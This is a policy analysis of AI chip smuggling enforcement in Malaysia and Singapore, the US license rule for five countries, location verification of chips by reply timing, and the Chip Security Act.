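A trader who breaks an American export rule in Malaysia has not necessarily broken Malaysian law. The government narrowed this gap on 14 July 2025 by requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reports that companies must also notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Importers still need no license, so Malaysian officials do not automatically learn which chips have entered the country.

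The legal basis is section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all clause for goods not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, it applies where there is knowledge or reasonable belief that the goods may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A defendant might argue in court that servers bound for a shopping website have nothing to do with such weapons. Adding the chips to the strategic items list would remove that argument. The ministry said in 2025 that it was reviewing this step (Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips*), but Malaysia's 2026 notification to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, still described the chips as "unlisted strategic goods".

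Customs officers have used the rule at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. On 15 October 2026 they inspected its free trade zone and found 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million, that were leaving without a permit under a false description. The airport's customs director linked them to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one involving the 72 servers that officers seized in June, according to Fortune. Officials had called in a Malaysian company that handled the October shipment.

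The October servers were worth about $407,000 each and the June ones about $180,000, so the later batch probably held newer chips. If every server had eight chips, the two seizures removed 816 chips from the trade. Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China in 2025 is 280,000, more than 300 times as many. The seizures show that Malaysian officers can stop a shipment when they inspect the right cargo, but not what share of the traffic they catch.

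### Singapore prosecutes the lie

Singapore has no equivalent permit rule for its police to enforce. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that the country does not enforce other states' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes companies that evade them through fraud. A buyer that tells an American supplier it will keep a server while planning to resell it may have committed fraud under Singapore's penal code. The maximum sentence is 20 years, the same as for conspiracy to violate American export law.

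Singapore police opened the main case after an anonymous tip. They charged three men in February 2025 and a fourth person in April 2026, then added charges in July. Between November 2023 and February 2025, three officers of the Aperia group of companies allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it bought. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that his company would hold its servers and lease them out (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026).

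The police can also restrict assets that they suspect were bought with the proceeds. They have barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million, which they allege Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, bought partly with S$38 million from the scheme. American officials struggle to collect fines from front companies that have disappeared, but the bungalow remains within reach of the Singapore police.

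On 13 November 2026 prosecutors extended the case to Aperia's customers. They brought 41 money-laundering charges against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial, two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) places the 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors argue that the servers are proceeds of crime if Aperia got them by fraud, and that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe they were. Each charge carries up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

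This reasoning lets prosecutors pursue the next buyer in the chain without proving where the servers ended up. The quantity is also much larger than in the Malaysian seizures, since 917 servers with eight chips each would hold about 7,300 chips. Singapore has now charged five people and six companies, and the allegations are still before the courts.

Fraud law is limited because a buyer who says nothing about the end user has not lied. Singapore's cases therefore depend on suppliers asking who the end user is, which American companies do largely because American rules push them to.

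Host countries also struggle to obtain evidence. The servers in the Megaspeed investigation went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singaporean market, and police needed records from the supplier and the destination countries to learn whether they had traveled further. The home affairs ministry says that Super Micro gave only limited cooperation and that American authorities have provided little help since Singapore first asked them in July 2025. In February 2026 the police concluded that they could not prove Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had made false declarations. They warned her for providing inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore.

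The US Department of Justice describes the June 2025 inspection of Megaspeed as a joint operation with Singaporean officers, but Singapore describes it as a voluntary check by BIS and says this was the first it had heard of American interest in the company. The Commerce Department had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and Singapore had done so in February 2025, so the two governments apparently investigated the same company for months without sharing information. In April 2026 Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told parliament that the US had not shared information about Singaporean involvement in the Super Micro indictment either (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026).

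Singapore can prosecute a resident whom American police cannot easily arrest, but only with proof, which the American supplier often holds. Secrecy can be sensible when an investigator does not know whom to trust, but it can also keep that proof from Singapore.

### Licenses for five countries

On 19 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped relying on checks after delivery in five of these countries and began requiring a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of the five. Until then, companies there could generally buy such chips without a license unless their parent was Chinese. The commerce secretary determined that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

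The requirement does not apply if the final recipient or end user has its headquarters in the United States, or belongs to a group that does. The exporter must report these sales to BIS. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore receive chips with only a report from the exporter, while a Malaysian company there has to apply and probably wait two months or more. Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way.

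Unlike a later inspection, a license lets officials ask who will use the chips before anyone has them, limit the quantity and attach reporting conditions. BIS had no such chance with many of Megaspeed's purchases.

The choice of countries is harder to defend. C4ADS traced restricted chips through Malaysia, Vietnam and India, but Vietnam and India are not among the five. The UAE also poses a risk of diversion, yet it received license-free access for selected buyers four months earlier. When Western governments pressed the middlemen in the Russian electronics trade, much of that trade moved to other countries, and chip smugglers can move too.

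The exclusion for American companies also relies more on where a company is based than on how it behaves. Large American cloud providers have much to lose from a violation, and American courts can reach them. But the buyer in the Texas smuggling case was a company in the United States, and it lied to its supplier as a foreign front company would. Whether the exclusion is safe will depend on how closely BIS reads the exporters' reports and how strictly it decides which companies qualify.

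Governments in the region have mostly avoided attacking the rule directly. Malaysia asked Washington for clarification, and The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for more guidance and support for companies. Singapore stressed its rule of law and said it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). *The US-China AI chip war*, an opinion article in Eco-Business, says Southeast Asian states face pressure to align their technology with one of the great powers while having to stop smuggling.

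BIS issued the rule without prior comment but is taking comments now. Commenters could usefully ask for a clear test for when a country can leave the list. That would give Malaysia a reason to pass the data center law it is considering and to require operators to disclose their tenants. Without such a test, a government that tightens enforcement takes on the extra work while its companies still need licenses.

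### Locating a chip by its reply time

All of these measures depend on somebody's statement about where the chips are. A chip can also help to confirm its own location. The leading method uses trusted computers at known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends a message over the internet, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance:

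distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. Suppose that a buyer has declared a chip in Johor, and a landmark in Singapore gets its reply after 3 milliseconds. The chip is then at most

½ × 3 × 200 = 300 kilometers away.

Even at the speed of light in empty space, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, the chip could be at most 450 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there through fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in Shenzhen.

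A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because an operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Each unexplained millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the radius in which the chip could be, so a slow reply proves little. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometers, a range that includes Shenzhen, but a congested line between Johor and Singapore could cause the same delay.

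The accuracy of location verification depends on having a landmark close by. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research finding that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. If 500 were spread evenly over the earth's 149 million square kilometers of land, each would cover about 298,000 square kilometers, equal to a circle with a radius of roughly 310 kilometers. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell Johor from Singapore or find a particular building. In northern Vietnam, near the Chinese border, officials would need landmarks much closer to the declared sites.

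GPS is far more precise than a response-time check, but its signals do not get through data center walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The article also notes that a response-time check need not expose the data the chip is processing.

Most of the technology needed to verify chips' locations already exists. Advanced chips can prove their identity cryptographically, and researchers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia H100s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. A former Intel firmware engineer quoted by AI Frontiers thinks Nvidia would need only a firmware update, which would take little work. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Washington think tank IAPS, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million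 to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, more cautiously describes the expected cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

Nvidia has acknowledged that a more modest system, which would send back limited data including location and system configuration, would be technically feasible, and it says its chips can already gather such data. This would help an honest customer keep track of its machines, but the data would be weaker evidence against a dishonest customer unless a trusted outsider could verify the location, which is the purpose of the landmarks.

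### What to do about silent chips

The simplest way for a smuggler to evade a location check is to keep the chip from answering it. A missing answer gives officials a better idea of where to send their few inspectors, but it does not prove diversion, because military and other secure sites also often disconnect their machines from the internet.

Suppose a country holds 100,000 exported chips, of which 5,000 have been diverted and never reply. If 5 percent of the other 95,000 are also silent, because of faults or security rules, then 4,750 lawful chips join the suspects. An inspector who follows up a silent chip has a

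5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 4,750) ≈ 51 percent

chance of having picked a diverted one, compared with 5 percent for a chip picked at random. If 30 percent of the lawful chips are silent, the chance falls to about 15 percent. That is still three times better than chance, but the inspectors would waste most of their trips. The value of the system depends heavily on how many honest owners take part, and nobody can measure that before trying it.

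CSET also concludes that location checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but it finds serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It prefers response-time checks, backed by physical inspections, to video inspections, inventory software or asking owners to mail chips in. It expects response-time checks to scale better than inspections as the number of chips grows.

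Any such system needs a register of where each chip is supposed to be. CSET recommends that one body stay responsible for it even if a chip changes hands several times, since otherwise each seller could shift responsibility to the next. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. A register could also have exposed some of the alleged deception in the Super Micro case, because a replica with a real serial-number label would lack the key needed to respond to the landmarks.

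| Method | What it can establish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Serial-number register | Who should hold each chip, and where | Depends on truthful updates after resale |
| Response-time check | That a particular chip is within some distance of a landmark | Silent chips; no view of who uses the chip |
| Announced inspection | That machines were present and running on one day | The owner has time to prepare |
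| Unannounced audit | The same, with less chance of staging | Needs access and, usually, the host country's consent |
| Tracker hidden in a shipment | The route of that shipment | Covers few shipments and stops working once someone removes it |

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in shipments of AI servers they thought likely to be diverted, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). Trackers help build a case against a known suspect, but they don't help count chips already installed.

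Timing checks also depend on how well the hardware protects each chip's secret key, because anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Even a perfect system would not identify the customer. A chip in the declared building in Johor could pass every location test while training a model for a company in Beijing, and this would come to light only if the operator disclosed it, either voluntarily or because a law required it to name its tenants.

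Response-time checks require less from the host government than inspections do, which is a political advantage, though host governments may not see it that way. An inspector has to enter the country, but a landmark server in Singapore can test chips in Johor, Malaysia, from across the border.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been debating whether to make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced would have required security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

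The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill does not specifically require location checks, so the department could choose audits instead. She objects that the deadlines are longer than in the 2025 bill, and that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could move incriminating goods before the auditors came.

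Her point about audits is sound, since the alleged smugglers in the Super Micro case are accused of staging replicas for an inspection. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another way to comply with the bill. Attestations would be weaker still, since the alleged smugglers easily produced false paperwork. The bill's effect would depend mostly on which method the department chose.

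Supporters see the flexibility as a strength. Heritage, a conservative think tank, argues that it lets companies decide how to verify their chips while allowing the Commerce Department to demand more. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, responds to Nvidia's slogan against backdoors and kill switches by quoting the bill, which says it may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. The group slightly overstates its case when it says the bill forbids kill switches, because the quoted clause only ensures that the law doesn't require one.

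Chipmakers have been inconsistent about whether chips can be tracked. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's technical staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but his account fits with what the company has acknowledged publicly. "Untested" is fairer than "infeasible", because nobody has run the method across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might want to defeat it.

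Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking cannot work at scale, because chips sit inside servers in layered and often opaque facilities, and that location means little without context. The second argument is stronger. A timing check does not require seeing into the facility, but it cannot show whether a tenant is lawful or forbidden.

The importing countries have said much more about licenses than about tracking. They are likely to worry that tracking would give an American company or agency a running record of machines on their territory, including those of their banks and ministries. Singapore, which declines to enforce foreign export rules, might also be asked to host the landmarks that help enforce them. But tracking could help these governments too. A Malaysian operator that could show its chips were still in Malaysia would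 have more than an assurance to offer a nervous bank or a BIS licensing officer. That is a reason to give host governments access to the results for their own territory, which would also have helped Singapore's police.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations over the act were continuing and that the final text of the defense bill was due in December.

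If the March text became law that month, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement, which would cover chips exported, re-exported or transferred from then on. Chips already in foreign data centers would be covered only if someone moved them lawfully, since smugglers would move them without seeking permission.
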